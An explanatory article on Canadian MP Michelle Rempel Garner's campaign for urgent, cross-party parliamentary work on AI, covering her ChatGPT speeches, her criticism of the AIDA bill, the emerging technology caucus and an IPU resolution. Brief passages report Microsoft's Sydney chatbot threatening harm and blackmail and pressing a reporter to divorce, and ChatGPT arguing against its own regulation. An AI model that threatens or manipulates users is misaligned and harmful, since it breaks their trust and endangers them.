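# Michelle Rempel Garner's calls for urgent, cross-party action on AI in Canada's Parliament

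## Who is Michelle Rempel Garner, and what was Parliament doing about AI when she took it up?

Michelle Rempel Garner is a Conservative politician who represents Calgary Nose Hill, a district in Alberta, in the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Canada's Parliament. She has sat in the House since 2011. From 2013 to 2015 she was minister of state for western economic diversification under Stephen Harper, and she has been in opposition since the Liberals took power in November 2015. At various times she has been her party's critic (its spokesperson opposite a minister) on immigration, industry, health and natural resources. The last of those posts ended in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that prompted her campaign for Parliament to treat AI as urgent and work on it across party lines.

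She already had a record on new technology. Before politics she worked in the University of Manitoba's technology commercialization division, and her first technology cause in Parliament was cryptocurrency. Hemmadi (2023), in *Rempel Garner, Deacon form multi-partisan ‘emerging tech caucus’*, called her an early parliamentary mover on Web3, a loose name for internet services built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies. In February 2022 she introduced a private member's bill, one that does not come from the government. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-249* (2022) would have required the finance minister to develop a national framework to encourage the growth of the cryptoasset sector. The House defeated it 199 to 119 on 23 November 2022, according to the voting record in the Parliament of Canada's *C-249*. The Conservative caucus voted for it, along with a few Liberals and independents,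 as CTV News reported in *Conservative MP's bill to encourage growth in cryptocurrency sector defeated*.

ChatGPT came out one week later, so she took up AI just after losing a vote on a bill about a different technology. That bill was mostly about growth, with little about restraint.

### How a bill moves, and what an opposition MP can do

A Canadian bill goes through three readings in each chamber. At first reading, the sponsor tables the text. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle and vote on whether to send it to a committee, a smaller group of MPs from several parties who hear witnesses and can amend the wording. The bill then returns to the House for the report stage and third reading, and the Senate, the appointed upper chamber, follows similar steps. The crypto bill was defeated at second reading, so it got no committee study.

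In practice, a bill can get less scrutiny than these stages suggest. The House of Commons of Canada's *Commons Debates* (2022), the official transcript known as Hansard, records a complaint about this from 5 December 2022, the day Rempel Garner first raised ChatGPT. Julie Vignola of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec, told the House that second reading is for pointing out what needs to change in a bill and committee is for changing it. But she said the committee on the government's economic bill had adopted its report in 20 minutes, leaving no time for anyone to propose amendments.

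The Liberals had no majority in 2022 and governed with the support of the New Democratic Party (NDP) under a written agreement. The Conservatives could win a vote against the government only with help from other parties, usually including the NDP.

An opposition MP has no say over the government's legislative program, but she can raise an issue in debate on almost any bill and move motions, including one to end the debate under way. She can also put written questions to the government through the Order Paper, the House's published agenda. Rempel Garner said in the same December sitting that one of her written questions had shown $400 million of spending on COVID testing at airports after other countries had dropped their testing requirements. In January 2023 another Conservative, Rachael Thomas, used a written question to ask which departments used AI, for what tasks and at what cost. Her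 question is on openparliament.ca (2023), a site that republishes the parliamentary record and lists Rempel Garner as "Michelle Rempel".

MPs can also set up informal groups, as Rempel Garner did in 2023 with the emerging technology caucus, but these groups cannot summon witnesses or amend bills.

### The AI law already before the House

When ChatGPT appeared, Parliament had an AI bill in front of it. The Liberal government had tabled Bill C-27 in June 2022, and it was mostly a privacy bill. The official summary, which openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* reproduces, sets out three parts:

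- Part 1 would have replaced the private-sector privacy rules in a law from 2000 with a new Consumer Privacy Protection Act.
- Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties.
- Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA.

AIDA's main duty fell on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, who would have had to take measures against the risks of harm and biased output. The minister could have ordered them to hand over records, and the act also provided for public reporting. It would also have prohibited possessing or using illegally obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, and making a system available if its use causes serious harm to people. In *Experts are begging governments to regulate AI. Where does Canada stand?*, a news story from the summer of 2023, Charles Morgan, a lawyer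 at McCarthy Tétrault, said companies would have to be transparent about their systems, explain them, keep records and have processes to reduce bias in their data, so that people would know when they were dealing with a machine and have some idea how it had reached a decision about them.

AIDA did not specify which systems were "high-impact". The government would define the term later in regulations, which are rules that ministers make under an Act without passing another bill. That could take several years. An MP reading AIDA in December 2022 could not have told from the text whether a general-purpose chatbot would count.

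The government presented this as a strength, partly because Canada would be early. A spokesperson for François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, called AIDA "one of the world's first legislative frameworks for AI" and said its guardrails would evolve with the technology. On 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT's release, the Liberal MP Francesco Sorbara had told the House that the act would raise Canadians' confidence in emerging technologies and support economic development from the responsible use of AI (openparliament.ca, 2022).

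The second part was flexibility. In the debate of 7 March 2023, Liberal MP Chandra Arya pointed out that Canada's privacy laws dated from before the iPhone and Facebook, and asked whether it was wise to fix a definition of AI in legislation when the technology was changing almost daily. Kevin Lamoureux, who often spoke for the government in the House, agreed. He said regulation was "by far the best way to go" and that he did not live in fear of AI.

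This argument has some merit. Amending an Act can take years, and a definition of AI from early 2022 would have looked dated by the end of that year. The drawback is that Parliament votes on a law without knowing how far it reaches, and ministers and officials decide that later. Partly for this reason, Rempel Garner was asking the House by April 2023 to shelve AIDA, which never became law.

### The speech of 5 December 2022

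Rempel Garner raised ChatGPT in a debate on Bill C-32, which carried out parts of the government's fall economic statement. She began with Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed, and said she worried about having "Cassandra moments" in the House. Most of what followed was about public debt, unfunded pensions, stagflation, anti-Western feeling abroad and dependence on expensive oil from hostile states. She argued that the bill dealt with none of these problems.

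Then she turned to a subject that had, she said, "never been talked about in the House of Commons, not once, I checked": generative AI, the kind of system that produces text or images on request. She told members that ChatGPT had come out the previous week and asked them to Google it. It would probably displace lawyers within a year, she said. It wrote its own code, and students would hand in papers it had written. (She was wrong about the lawyers, at least on that timetable. The other two have held up better.)

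She had also asked ChatGPT to introduce itself to the House of Commons and argue that its development should not be regulated, and she read out the answer. According to the answer, ChatGPT could improve productivity and make services more efficient, while regulation would hold back research, put up barriers for users and stifle innovation. When she finished reading, she said, "Welcome to the future, Mr. Speaker."

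She warned that Canada had no resilience if white-collar jobs disappeared during a downturn, no plan for retraining and no grasp of the ethics. She told colleagues to start over on the spending bill, but she asked for very little on AI itself and did not mention AIDA.

Her "not once" applies only to generative AI, which nobody had discussed, if her check was right. AI in general had come up in the House only a week earlier, in the second-reading debate on Bill C-27. In that debate, the Conservative Rick Perkins talked about neural nets and said that AI had chosen all the targets in a conflict in Azerbaijan, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022). Another member called AI "a brand new area" and asked a colleague whether he felt "we are ready to legislate" (openparliament.ca, 2022). Sorbara, who had argued for AIDA that day,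 spoke just before Rempel Garner on 5 December.

Openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #141 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) records questions from three members after her speech. Mark Gerretsen, a Liberal, said he would focus on the first half of the speech and asked why Conservatives opposed dental care for children. Rachel Blaney of the NDP asked about homeless seniors. Only Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc took up the AI passage, thanking her for her foresight and using it to ask about reforming employment insurance. In reply, she came closest that day to proposing an AI policy, calling for training in ethics and in how to use AI, and for fewer of the taxes and regulations that hold back growth elsewhere in the economy.

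Hansard records Rempel Garner's speech on Monday 5 December 2022, shortly before four in the afternoon. That was five days after ChatGPT's release, which is very quick for a parliament. *"Dark times ahead!" warns Canadian Conservative MP* (2022), a blog post, dates the speech to 6 December, but Hansard is the better authority. In the summer of 2023 she told a reporter that she had seen ChatGPT the week it launched and felt that everything had changed, and the reporter wrote that she spoke about it in Parliament "the next day". But in April 2023 she had told the House that she first used it the day after its release, which would be 1 December, four days before the speech. She probably hadn't given an earlier speech on the subject, since she said on 5 December that nobody had yet raised it.

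### Was she the first legislator in the world?

On 30 November 2023, the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Rempel Garner told the House she thought she had been "the first legislator in the world" to draw fellow members' attention to it from the floor of a chamber (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2023).

She was ahead of the better-known cases. On 20 December 2022, fifteen days after her, the British Conservative MP Luke Evans read out a ChatGPT text in the House of Commons in London. "I think this may be a first," he said, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022). Evans asked for something more definite than she had, a regulator for algorithms and AI, as ITV News reported in *Tory MP Luke Evans reads out AI-generated speech in House of Commons* (2022). ChatGPT first appeared in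 the US Congress in January 2023, according to *Congressman Reads ChatGPT-Generated Speech in House of Representatives* (2023). Australia followed in February, when the Labor MP Julian Hill gave what was probably that parliament's first speech with passages by ChatGPT, which NDTV covered in *Australian Lawmaker Says AI Could Cause "Mass Destruction"*.

None of this confirms her claim. To confirm it, someone would have to search the records of every legislature that sat between 30 November and 5 December 2022, in every language, and there is no sign that anyone has. She may well be right, since the window is short and includes a weekend.

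### How little notice Ottawa took

In March 2023 Jordan Leichnitz, an Ottawa consultant who had worked for four NDP leaders, wrote in *The Rise of AI Politics* that ChatGPT had passed over Canadian politics "with barely a blip", although it had 100 million users two months after launch. The column's one exception was Rempel Garner and her "curious thought experiment". Leichnitz noted that the chatbot's argument was rather libertarian, and that Rempel Garner's prompting had a lot to do with it.

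This is a columnist's impression rather than a count, and it misses some things. Champagne had called an urgent meeting of the government's advisory council on AI after ChatGPT came out, and Thomas had submitted her written question in January. But a month after the column, Rempel Garner gave much the same picture, telling the House that Parliament had made only "a handful of mentions" of the issue, in a speech recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. She had an interest in saying so, but Leichnitz, from the other side of politics, had no obvious reason to flatter her.

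By late March, a few more members had started experimenting with ChatGPT. On 23 March, the Liberal John McKay told the House that a colleague had just used it to write a speech on McKay's modern slavery bill from a few typed words. Legislators were so far behind, he said in remarks on openparliament.ca, that "we do not even know how far behind we are". Five days later, a Bloc MP had ChatGPT write a question about the government's slowness in passing Bill C-27. The result, also on openparliament.ca, wrongly described the bill as a law to protect workers' pensions when an employer goes bankrupt.

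## What did she ask Parliament to do, and why did she call it urgent?

In February 2023 Rempel Garner published an essay on AI policy with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. On 23 December 2022 she had spoken at an online event that Marcus helped organise on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can. Marcus (2022) reported in *An epic AI Debate* that she worried about whether elected officials were ready for AI and could work together across party lines well enough to make policy for it.

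### The essay with Marcus

Marcus and Rempel Garner wrote *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* in response to Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it had just added to its Bing search engine. A week after its release, Sydney made news for suggesting it would harm and blackmail users. It also told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to divorce. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 when it began producing racist abuse. Marcus and Rempel Garner argued that competition with Google was pushing Microsoft to release products it had not properly vetted. They also thought most governments were too slow and knew too little to keep up.

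Marcus and Rempel Garner saw three options. Governments could leave the companies alone, or shut down AI research altogether, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed. The pair preferred a middle course, in which governments would allow controlled research but pause large-scale deployment until they had a way to make sure systems were safe.

Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted authorities to judge major AI releases on evidence of safety, much as regulators judge drugs during trials, with severe penalties for misuse. A company tests a new drug on a small group of people, then on larger groups, and can move to the next stage only when regulators are satisfied with the evidence so far. Publicly funded research on people also needs approval from an ethics board. As a warning, the essay cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and had reached the market because of weak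 oversight.

Under Marcus and Rempel Garner's plan, a laboratory could keep building and studying a new chatbot but could not offer it to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Their proposed pause had no end date. The better-known open letter that Elon Musk and others signed a month later instead asked for a six-month pause in developing more advanced systems, according to Sookman (2023) in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*.

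Separating research from deployment makes sense if most of the harm comes from how many people use a system, as with misinformation and plagiarism. It does much less to prevent harm from a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory or that somebody steals from it. The comparison with drugs is also weak in one respect, because a trial usually tests one product for one condition, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. A regulator would first have to decide what to test. The essay does not discuss this, or how many users would make a deployment "large-scale".

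Marcus cited the essay in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 and linked to it in his written answers to senators in June. He added some detail in those answers, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), proposing that small research releases should need little more than registration. A company planning a large release would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and outside experts could demand more data before accepting it.

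### The speech of 20 April 2023

Rempel Garner raised these ideas in the House on 20 April 2023, in the second-reading debate on Bill C-27. Her whole speech was about AIDA. A few minutes before she spoke, René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois had asked another Conservative, Stephanie Kusie, whether the bill was still valid now that ChatGPT existed or whether Parliament needed to start over. Kusie replied that there was a lot of work to do, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

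Rempel Garner favoured starting over. She said reading AIDA four months after ChatGPT's release was like reading a bill to regulate "scribes and calligraphers" four months after the printing press arrived. She said the technology had gone far beyond what the drafters probably considered, had many more users than they expected, and had changed the world's idea of what AI could do. She added that experts thought AGI would now come sooner, but did not name any.

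She argued for urgency mostly by citing developments in the ten months since the government had tabled the bill. She mentioned the chatbot Sydney and a man who had allegedly killed himself after exchanges with a chatbot. She also said that industries were already feeling the disruption, that anyone could now make a realistic fake video, and that disinformation had become much easier to produce.

Is the printing-press comparison fair? Ministers could have stretched "high-impact" to cover chatbots when they wrote the regulations. But the government had published an explanatory paper in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out, and it gives a fair idea of what officials had in mind. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* lists four kinds of system of interest:

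- systems that screen people for jobs or services
- biometric systems
- systems that influence behaviour at scale, such as the ones that recommend content online
- systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving

The list doesn't include general-purpose chatbots, though they might fit under influencing behaviour. This supports her view that AIDA was designed for an earlier kind of AI.

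### Her objections to AIDA

Her first objection was that AIDA would take regulation away from legislators and leave it to a few regulators "behind closed doors". Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, had made the same complaint on his blog ten days earlier. He compared the bill to an income tax law that let the minister decide who pays, on what income and with what deductions. He argued that nobody would accept such a law just because the government had also published a helpful guide, and that the AIDA companion document, like such a guide, had no legal force.

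But Sookman also asked whether it was too early for Canada to regulate AI, and he favoured the British approach of leaving AI to existing regulators. Rempel Garner wanted rules sooner, so people who agreed that AIDA was an empty shell still disagreed about what should replace it.

She also said that the bill focused on punishment when Canada needed a plan for an economy driven by AI, and that the final rules were years away. She was right about the timing. Once the bill became law, the government expected to take two years to put the regulations in place: six months consulting, twelve months drafting, three months consulting on the drafts and three months bringing them into force. AIDA would therefore not apply before 2025.

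The complaint about punishment is weaker. The fines were large, with a maximum of $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, for the most serious offences, according to the *Bill C-27 summary* from ISED, the department responsible for the bill. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules* that AI startup founders were worried about both the fines and the missing detail. But the government planned to start with education and guidelines and to use penalties only after businesses had had time to adjust, according to *ISED Releases Companion to Proposed AI Law* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm McMillan. The government also had an economic plan outside the bill, a national AI strategy dating from 2017 with $568 million behind it. Rempel Garner had herself called for severe penalties in the essay with Marcus.

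### What she wanted instead

"AIDA needs to be shelved," she told the House. She wanted the government to rethink its approach in public, with help from industry and civil society.

Rempel Garner first asked MPs "of all political stripes" to become subject matter experts in AI because, she said, everything in their constituencies was going to change. This appeal is missing from the version she published in her newsletter. More practically, she asked the relevant committees to study AI and invited colleagues to join a working group of MPs and senators that she was setting up with Senator Colin Deacon. She wanted Parliament to then agree on a set of principles and direct the government to follow them.

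In her January newsletter essay, *Government + AI = does not compute* (2023), she already called AIDA narrow and punitive and compared governments' efforts to regulate the digital economy to playing an MP4 file on a VCR. But she asked only that the government and Parliament urgently study AGI and related technologies during 2023. By April she had a list of principles and wanted the bill withdrawn.

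### The seven principles

The principles are easier to follow in the newsletter version of the speech, *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind* (2023), where she numbered them. (The subtitle there calls Canada's response "negligent", a word she did not use in the House.) She dealt with four of them quickly:

- **A global approach.** She feared a patchwork of national rules and cited a proposal from that week's *Economist*. Marcus and Reuel, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, wanted global governance of AI to become a priority. Rempel Garner mentioned their comparison with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states. They had also cited a stronger model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspection rights, according to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation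 of AI*.
- **Research with safety checks.** She repeated the argument from drug trials and mentioned the pause on deployment, but only as something she and Marcus had suggested. She did not ask the House to adopt it.
- **Education.** Workers would need new skills, such as how to prompt an AI system, and new AI businesses would need room to grow.
- **Privacy and intellectual property.** She raised the questions of how companies had obtained the data they trained their models on and who owned what the models produced.

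She defined alignment as how to develop "immutable guard rails" so that an AI system works toward its intended goals. She told the House that this problem was still unsolved and that companies were racing to release products when they should have been solving it. As proof that the industry could not regulate itself, she cited Sydney, a chatbot she said Microsoft had released despite knowing about its troubling behaviour. In February she and Marcus had been more careful, writing that Microsoft "likely" knew. One release by one company can't prove that a whole industry is unable to regulate itself, although it is a good reason not to take the companies' word for it. She said government had a role in alignment but did not say what it was. The January essay gives a partial answer, that governments can pay for broad research that private investors won't fund.

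She warned that rigid definitions would soon be out of date and that a badly aimed rule could stop useful growth without making anyone safer. She said the government would need to act openly and with "uncharacteristic nimbleness", and to put people who knew the subject in charge. She did not want the work done "off the corner of the desks of a patchwork of bureaucrats".

Her last principle was about AI that could surpass human abilities. She argued that governments assume humans are the most intelligent beings, so they judge technology by how useful it is to people and have no way of dealing with technology that could judge how useful people are to it. She gave the example of fire, which the law lets people use to heat a house but not to burn down somebody else's. She asked what a government would do if fire became sentient and made these decisions itself.

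She took this passage almost word for word from the January 2023 essay, though in the speech she dated it to January 2022. The example is a little dated, because in January she had described AGI as AI that "could demonstrate sentience", while in April she defined it as AI that meets or surpasses people at doing tasks, learning and understanding. A system could pursue goals its owners never intended without feeling anything, so her point holds even if the fire is not sentient.

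She was right that AIDA did not deal with this, but she only asked the House a question about it and proposed no policy. Her co-author, Marcus, was also less sure that AGI was close. In January she had written that it would probably arrive in the short to medium term, while he reported that none of the speakers at the December debate thought current AI was anything like AGI.

### The replies from other parties

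Three members from three other parties questioned her, and all of them were polite. None defended AIDA, but none agreed to shelve it either.

Rob Oliphant, a Liberal and parliamentary secretary to the foreign minister, thanked her for a thoughtful speech. He mentioned the work that Mila, a Quebec AI institute, was doing with UNESCO, and asked whether there was a way to govern AI well and also use it for good. She said she had once spoken in a debate on a similar topic with Noam Chomsky and "the Montreal institute for artificial intelligence". (This was probably the December event, which Marcus ran with Montreal.AI, a different organisation from Mila.) She said AI was out of the tube like toothpaste, and people now had to put guardrails around it. She assured Oliphant that she was not speaking "maliciously" against AIDA, which was written before the recent advances, and urged him to tell his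 caucus to take it out of the bill.

Villemure asked whether she was worried about how ChatGPT obtained its data. She said she was, and called the situation "the Wild West", with no rules. That was an exaggeration, since Canada's privacy law already covered how businesses use personal information. She argued that data crosses borders so easily that countries would have to work on the problem together. Then she brought up the working group again and said she hoped for some consensus "before we have entrenched partisan positions on this".

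Don Davies of the NDP asked about the privacy part of the bill, which he thought gave businesses too many ways to use people's data without their consent. Rempel Garner said this was an excellent point and that she would follow the matter if the bill reached committee, but she thought it should not get that far. She said the government had added AIDA as an afterthought and had really written two bills, one of them already obsolete. She argued that separating them would give the House time for Davies's privacy questions. The bill went to committee four days later with AIDA still in it.

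Positions may already have been hardening. The next speaker, fellow Conservative Marty Morantz, warned that Bill C-27 would stifle Canada's emerging AI sector. Rempel Garner had some sympathy with that, but she had just spent ten minutes arguing that companies were releasing AI too fast.

### Could a fresh start have been faster?

Rempel Garner thought that rules in 2025 would come too late. Yet she wanted Parliament to drop its only AI bill, Bill C-27, and to learn the subject, consult widely, debate in the open and coordinate with other countries. The bill had already been in the House for ten months without finishing second reading.

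She said a pause on large new releases would give Parliament time to do the work properly, and that one country could act without waiting for the rest, as Italy had just done by banning ChatGPT. But she pressed for the pause less than for any other part of her program. She named no law that would allow it and did not ask the government to look for one.

AIDA's timetable also supports her case. At least two years of consultation and drafting would have followed the bill's passage, so starting again might have caused less delay than it seemed. A new bill's rules could have taken effect as soon as AIDA's if Parliament had written more of them into the Act itself and the parties had agreed on the principles early enough to pass it quickly. Her cross-party group was an attempt to get that agreement. However, she gave no deadline for any of this and proposed no temporary rules.

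The harder problem is that she wanted flexible rules but also wanted Parliament to control them. She objected to the government leaving the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, but its reason for doing so was very close to her argument for flexibility. One solution would be for Parliament to set the principles and main duties, let regulators fill in the details, and review their work regularly. She proposed that Parliament direct the government to use certain principles, which goes some way toward this, but she did not say who would write the definitions or how MPs would check them.

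## How did she try to get MPs and senators of all parties to study AI together?

In April 2023, Rempel Garner invited colleagues to join a working group that became the Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology. She traced the group back to her ChatGPT speech of December 2022. In *Experts are begging governments to regulate AI. Where does Canada stand?*, she said that members of other parties came to ask her about the technology after the speech. She concluded that Parliament had to learn about it quickly and without partisanship, or MPs would respond to AI only later, under political pressure. Little of this interest appears in Hansard, so most of it must have been private. She told Hemmadi that the same thing happened when AIDA came up for debate, with legislators admitting privately that they needed to catch up.

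Her partner in the caucus was Colin Deacon, a Liberal-appointed senator who sat as an independent. Deacon had often argued in the technology press for open banking (which lets customers share their bank data with other firms) and for better digital services in government. He said that she proposed the caucus during a conversation about ChatGPT and that he agreed immediately.

The Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology launched on 19 May 2023. Rempel Garner wanted a "nimble forum" that would put parliamentarians in touch with people working on AI, blockchain and similar technologies, according to BetaKit's *Caucus group launched to deal with emerging technology like AI, blockchain*. The forum would first educate members and then, where possible, find principles they agreed on. On its website, the caucus said it existed because technology often moves faster than government, which does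 some harm to both economic growth and public safety. Both supporters and opponents of more regulation could accept that reason.

Deacon worried mainly about pace. He told BetaKit that Bill C-27 was probably a year from passing and that the regulations would take another two or three years. On that estimate, Canada would not have had working AI rules until 2026 or 2027, even later than the government expected.

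The two founders disagreed on some points. Deacon thought a pause on large language models was unreasonable because "bad actors" would carry on while the good ones stopped. He was objecting to the open letter's proposed halt to training, not the pause on deployment that Rempel Garner and Marcus wanted, so one could hold both views. But the caucus could hardly have campaigned for any pause when one of its founders had said this publicly.

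By 22 June the caucus had two more co-chairs, Anthony Housefather, a Liberal MP, and Brian Masse of the NDP.

### Meetings without powers

In May the founders hoped to meet every week or two with people from industry, universities and civil society groups. During Parliament's summer break, the caucus met a different group of witnesses every two weeks. Rempel Garner wanted a "critical mass" of parliamentarians who understood the technology and had begun to form policy ideas by the fall, when the Industry committee would begin its study of Bill C-27.

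The caucus had none of a committee's powers over witnesses or bills, so Deacon planned to take any good ideas to a wider group of parliamentarians, who could then act on them through the usual channels. Because the caucus was informal, MPs and senators could meet together over the summer without a motion from either chamber. However, it seems to have published no list of witnesses and no transcripts of their testimony, as House committees do.

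The caucus's membership is also unclear. At the launch, Deacon said at least eight senators had joined, from three of the main groups in the Senate, and Rempel Garner said MPs from all parties had already taken part. Both declined to name anyone. Eight is a decent start in a chamber of 105 seats, but there is no figure for MPs, and "taken part" could mean coming to one meeting. The Wire Report's *Technology changes to be studied by all-party caucus in Parliament* (2023) describes the caucus as a place where members of all parties "can learn", so all were welcome, but this doesn't show who attended.

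Only the four co-chairs' names are public: a Conservative, a Liberal, a New Democrat and an independent senator. The Bloc Québécois had no co-chair, although two Bloc MPs, Sébastien Lemire and René Villemure, had responded to her speeches with interest. Keeping the membership list private may have made it easier for members to admit how little they knew, but outsiders can't check how close the group came to including all parties.

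### How people received it

Deacon promoted the caucus in the Senate on 22 June 2023, according to the transcript in the Senate of Canada's *Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology* (2023). He credited Rempel Garner with proposing it, called it "vehemently non-partisan" and invited senators to learn about AI, blockchain, quantum computing and the use of personal data. He said "we regulate in decades" while these technologies change every month.

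In the same statement he made a second proposal, which came out of the Senate's work on a bill to modernize regulation. He wanted the federal government to consistently use regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test new products and regulators learn how they work. He also wanted regulators to accept technical standards as equivalent to regulations, because standards are quicker to update. This was more specific than anything Rempel Garner had suggested for keeping rules flexible.

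BetaKit questioned whether the two chambers could cooperate in this way. It cited Bill C-11, the online streaming law that Parliament passed in April 2023 with more than 100 amendments, after senators refused to let the government rush them.

The Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for growing Canadian technology companies, welcomed the caucus. Nick Schiavo, the council's director of federal affairs, said the caucus had to "build bridges to industry" and speak regularly to Canadians who were bringing technology to market.

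Tim Boucher, a blogger who was following AIDA, thought Rempel Garner seemed "the right amount of worried" about AI, but he disliked her remark that recommendations should draw on industry and academics and could come together very quickly. He argued that companies have a strong interest in making their products look good, and that academics mostly know the technology through theory and criticism. If MPs asked only these two groups, they would learn how the products behaved in practice only from the people selling them. He wanted MPs to hear from heavy users too, and he emailed a set of proposed terms of service for AI to everyone he could find on the caucus.

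Boucher's point about incentives was fair, but he based it on one quotation. The founders had said from the start that they would hear from civil society groups. Without a witness list, nobody can tell whether they did, or how much time those groups got compared with companies.

### The September 2023 report

The caucus published a report on its summer meetings in September 2023. Goldberg, in *Emerging technology policy*, a post on his blog about telecommunications, listed its five findings:

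- Canada needs more forums where members of all parties, in both chambers, can discuss and learn about issues like AI.
- Canada can benefit from working with other countries on these issues.
- Standards and other tools could help to deal with AI until legislation is in force.
- Government should look for ways to regulate with more agility.
- Canada should consider what other countries are doing and how it could adapt their approaches.

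Goldberg, who had argued for "regulatory humility", liked the fourth finding best. In it, the caucus argued that agile regulation would keep Canada's digital economy from falling behind and let government address concerns sooner.

Hardly anyone could object to these findings, which is also their weakness. They include no specific rules, and the first is essentially a call for more groups like the caucus. The third and fourth are close to what Deacon had told the Senate in June, and the second and fifth match Rempel Garner's wish for a global approach. Her more contentious ideas, such as the pause on deployment and the withdrawal of AIDA, are missing. The third finding is even worded as if legislation were on its way, five months after she had asked the House to shelve the only AI bill it had. With a Liberal as one of its four co-chairs, the group probably could not have agreed on more.

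In *Policy Recommendations for Canada's AI Act*, a Canadian who had written an essay on AI and open knowledge describes sending it to Rempel Garner as summer reading for the caucus. Some weeks later, her policy adviser replied with the September report and suggested a phone call. A few days after the call, the essayist received an invitation to submit a written brief to the Industry committee, and did so on 24 October 2023. Its five recommendations included a levy on companies that train commercial generative AI on large amounts of public data. The timing suggests that the call led to the invitation, though this is not certain. If it did, the caucus was bringing newcomers into the formal process, at least one of them from outside the two groups Boucher was worried about.

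### What became of the caucus

There seems to be no public record of the caucus after the fall of 2023, whether a second report, a notice of later meetings or an announcement that it had closed. It may have kept meeting privately, as such groups can, or it may have stopped once the Industry committee took up Bill C-27. Nothing shows that it survived the federal election of April 2025, in which Masse lost his seat.

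Deacon, at least, remained interested in AI. In 2026 he was one of several senators who backed a statement by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Liberal, Conservative and Bloc MPs also signed. The statement calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligent AI, on the principle of "trust but verify". In 2023, by contrast, Deacon had dismissed even a six-month pause, objecting that bad actors would simply carry on, a concern that verification would partly address.

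By December 2026, MPs from more than one party were interested in a permanent House committee on AI, as Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*. The idea goes further than the caucus's first finding, since such a committee could summon witnesses.

### The human resources committee's study of AI and work

In April 2023, Rempel Garner also asked the relevant committees to study AI. On 2 June, the House human resources and skills committee (HUMA) agreed to study how AI would affect the Canadian labour force. Its motion called for at least five meetings, testimony from Statistics Canada and the ministers of innovation and labour, and a formal government response. The committee heard 21 witnesses and received 10 written briefs, according to its report, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the Canadian Labour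 Force*.

The timing fits her request, but there is no sign that she was involved. The motion mentions neither her nor the caucus. When the committee met on 8 November 2023, Michelle Ferreri opened the questioning for the Conservatives.

That hearing was directly relevant to the warning about white-collar jobs in Rempel Garner's first ChatGPT speech. Morgan Frank, who studies the labour market at the University of Pittsburgh, told MPs that researchers had long assumed creative and white-collar workers were safe from automation, and that generative AI had overturned this assumption. He expected it to take over particular tasks and change the skills people need, but not to eliminate whole occupations.

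Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University was more critical. In the transcript of the House of Commons HUMA Committee, *Evidence* (2023), he complained that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public, and workers had started using it, before anyone had time to think about how it should enter the workplace. Ferreri told him that his testimony seemed "almost anti-AI" and that the technology was already out. McKelvey answered that he was only cautious. Rempel Garner had been making much the same complaint about Microsoft since February, so even her own party had not yet agreed on how worried to be.

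The rest of the evidence was not very alarming. An economist from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, said firms had reported no massive effect on employment, and Statistics Canada said only 3.1% of Canadian firms had ever adopted AI. Both findings came from surveys in 2022, so they are of very little use for judging ChatGPT's impact.

The committee recommended that the government review federal labour law, invest in skills training and work with provinces and unions on a framework for the ethical use of AI at work. It also wanted the Privacy Commissioner to examine how AI affects workers' privacy. Rempel Garner had called for retraining in both her early speeches, but so had many of the witnesses.

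### Taking the idea to other parliaments

Rempel Garner's role was much clearer at the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. Its assemblies pass resolutions, which do not bind governments. In October 2023, she attended its assembly in Luanda, Angola, as one of four Canadian delegates, with a Liberal MP, an NDP MP and a Conservative senator.

At the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), she and Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian MP, proposed AI's effect on democracy, human rights and the rule of law as the topic of a resolution. Rempel Garner argued that parliamentarians had to understand AI fully before they could contribute to policy on it. She also said that people were using it to exploit women and children and that it could badly disrupt elections, according to the *Report of the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union*. The IPU's committee on democracy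 and human rights accepted the topic and made the two women co-rapporteurs, the members who draft a resolution and steer it through. The IPU had therefore already agreed to take up the motion when she announced it in November.

Like the caucus, they started by teaching. In early 2024 they organised three online workshops for parliamentarians, which Rempel Garner and Lugangira (2024) describe in *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights*, their memorandum on the draft. Rempel Garner moderated the first, on 22 January, where Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, was one of two experts who explained recent advances. The second workshop covered effects on society, and the third covered how governments were responding. In March she introduced the resolution at the next assembly, in Geneva, according to a Parliament of Canada report.

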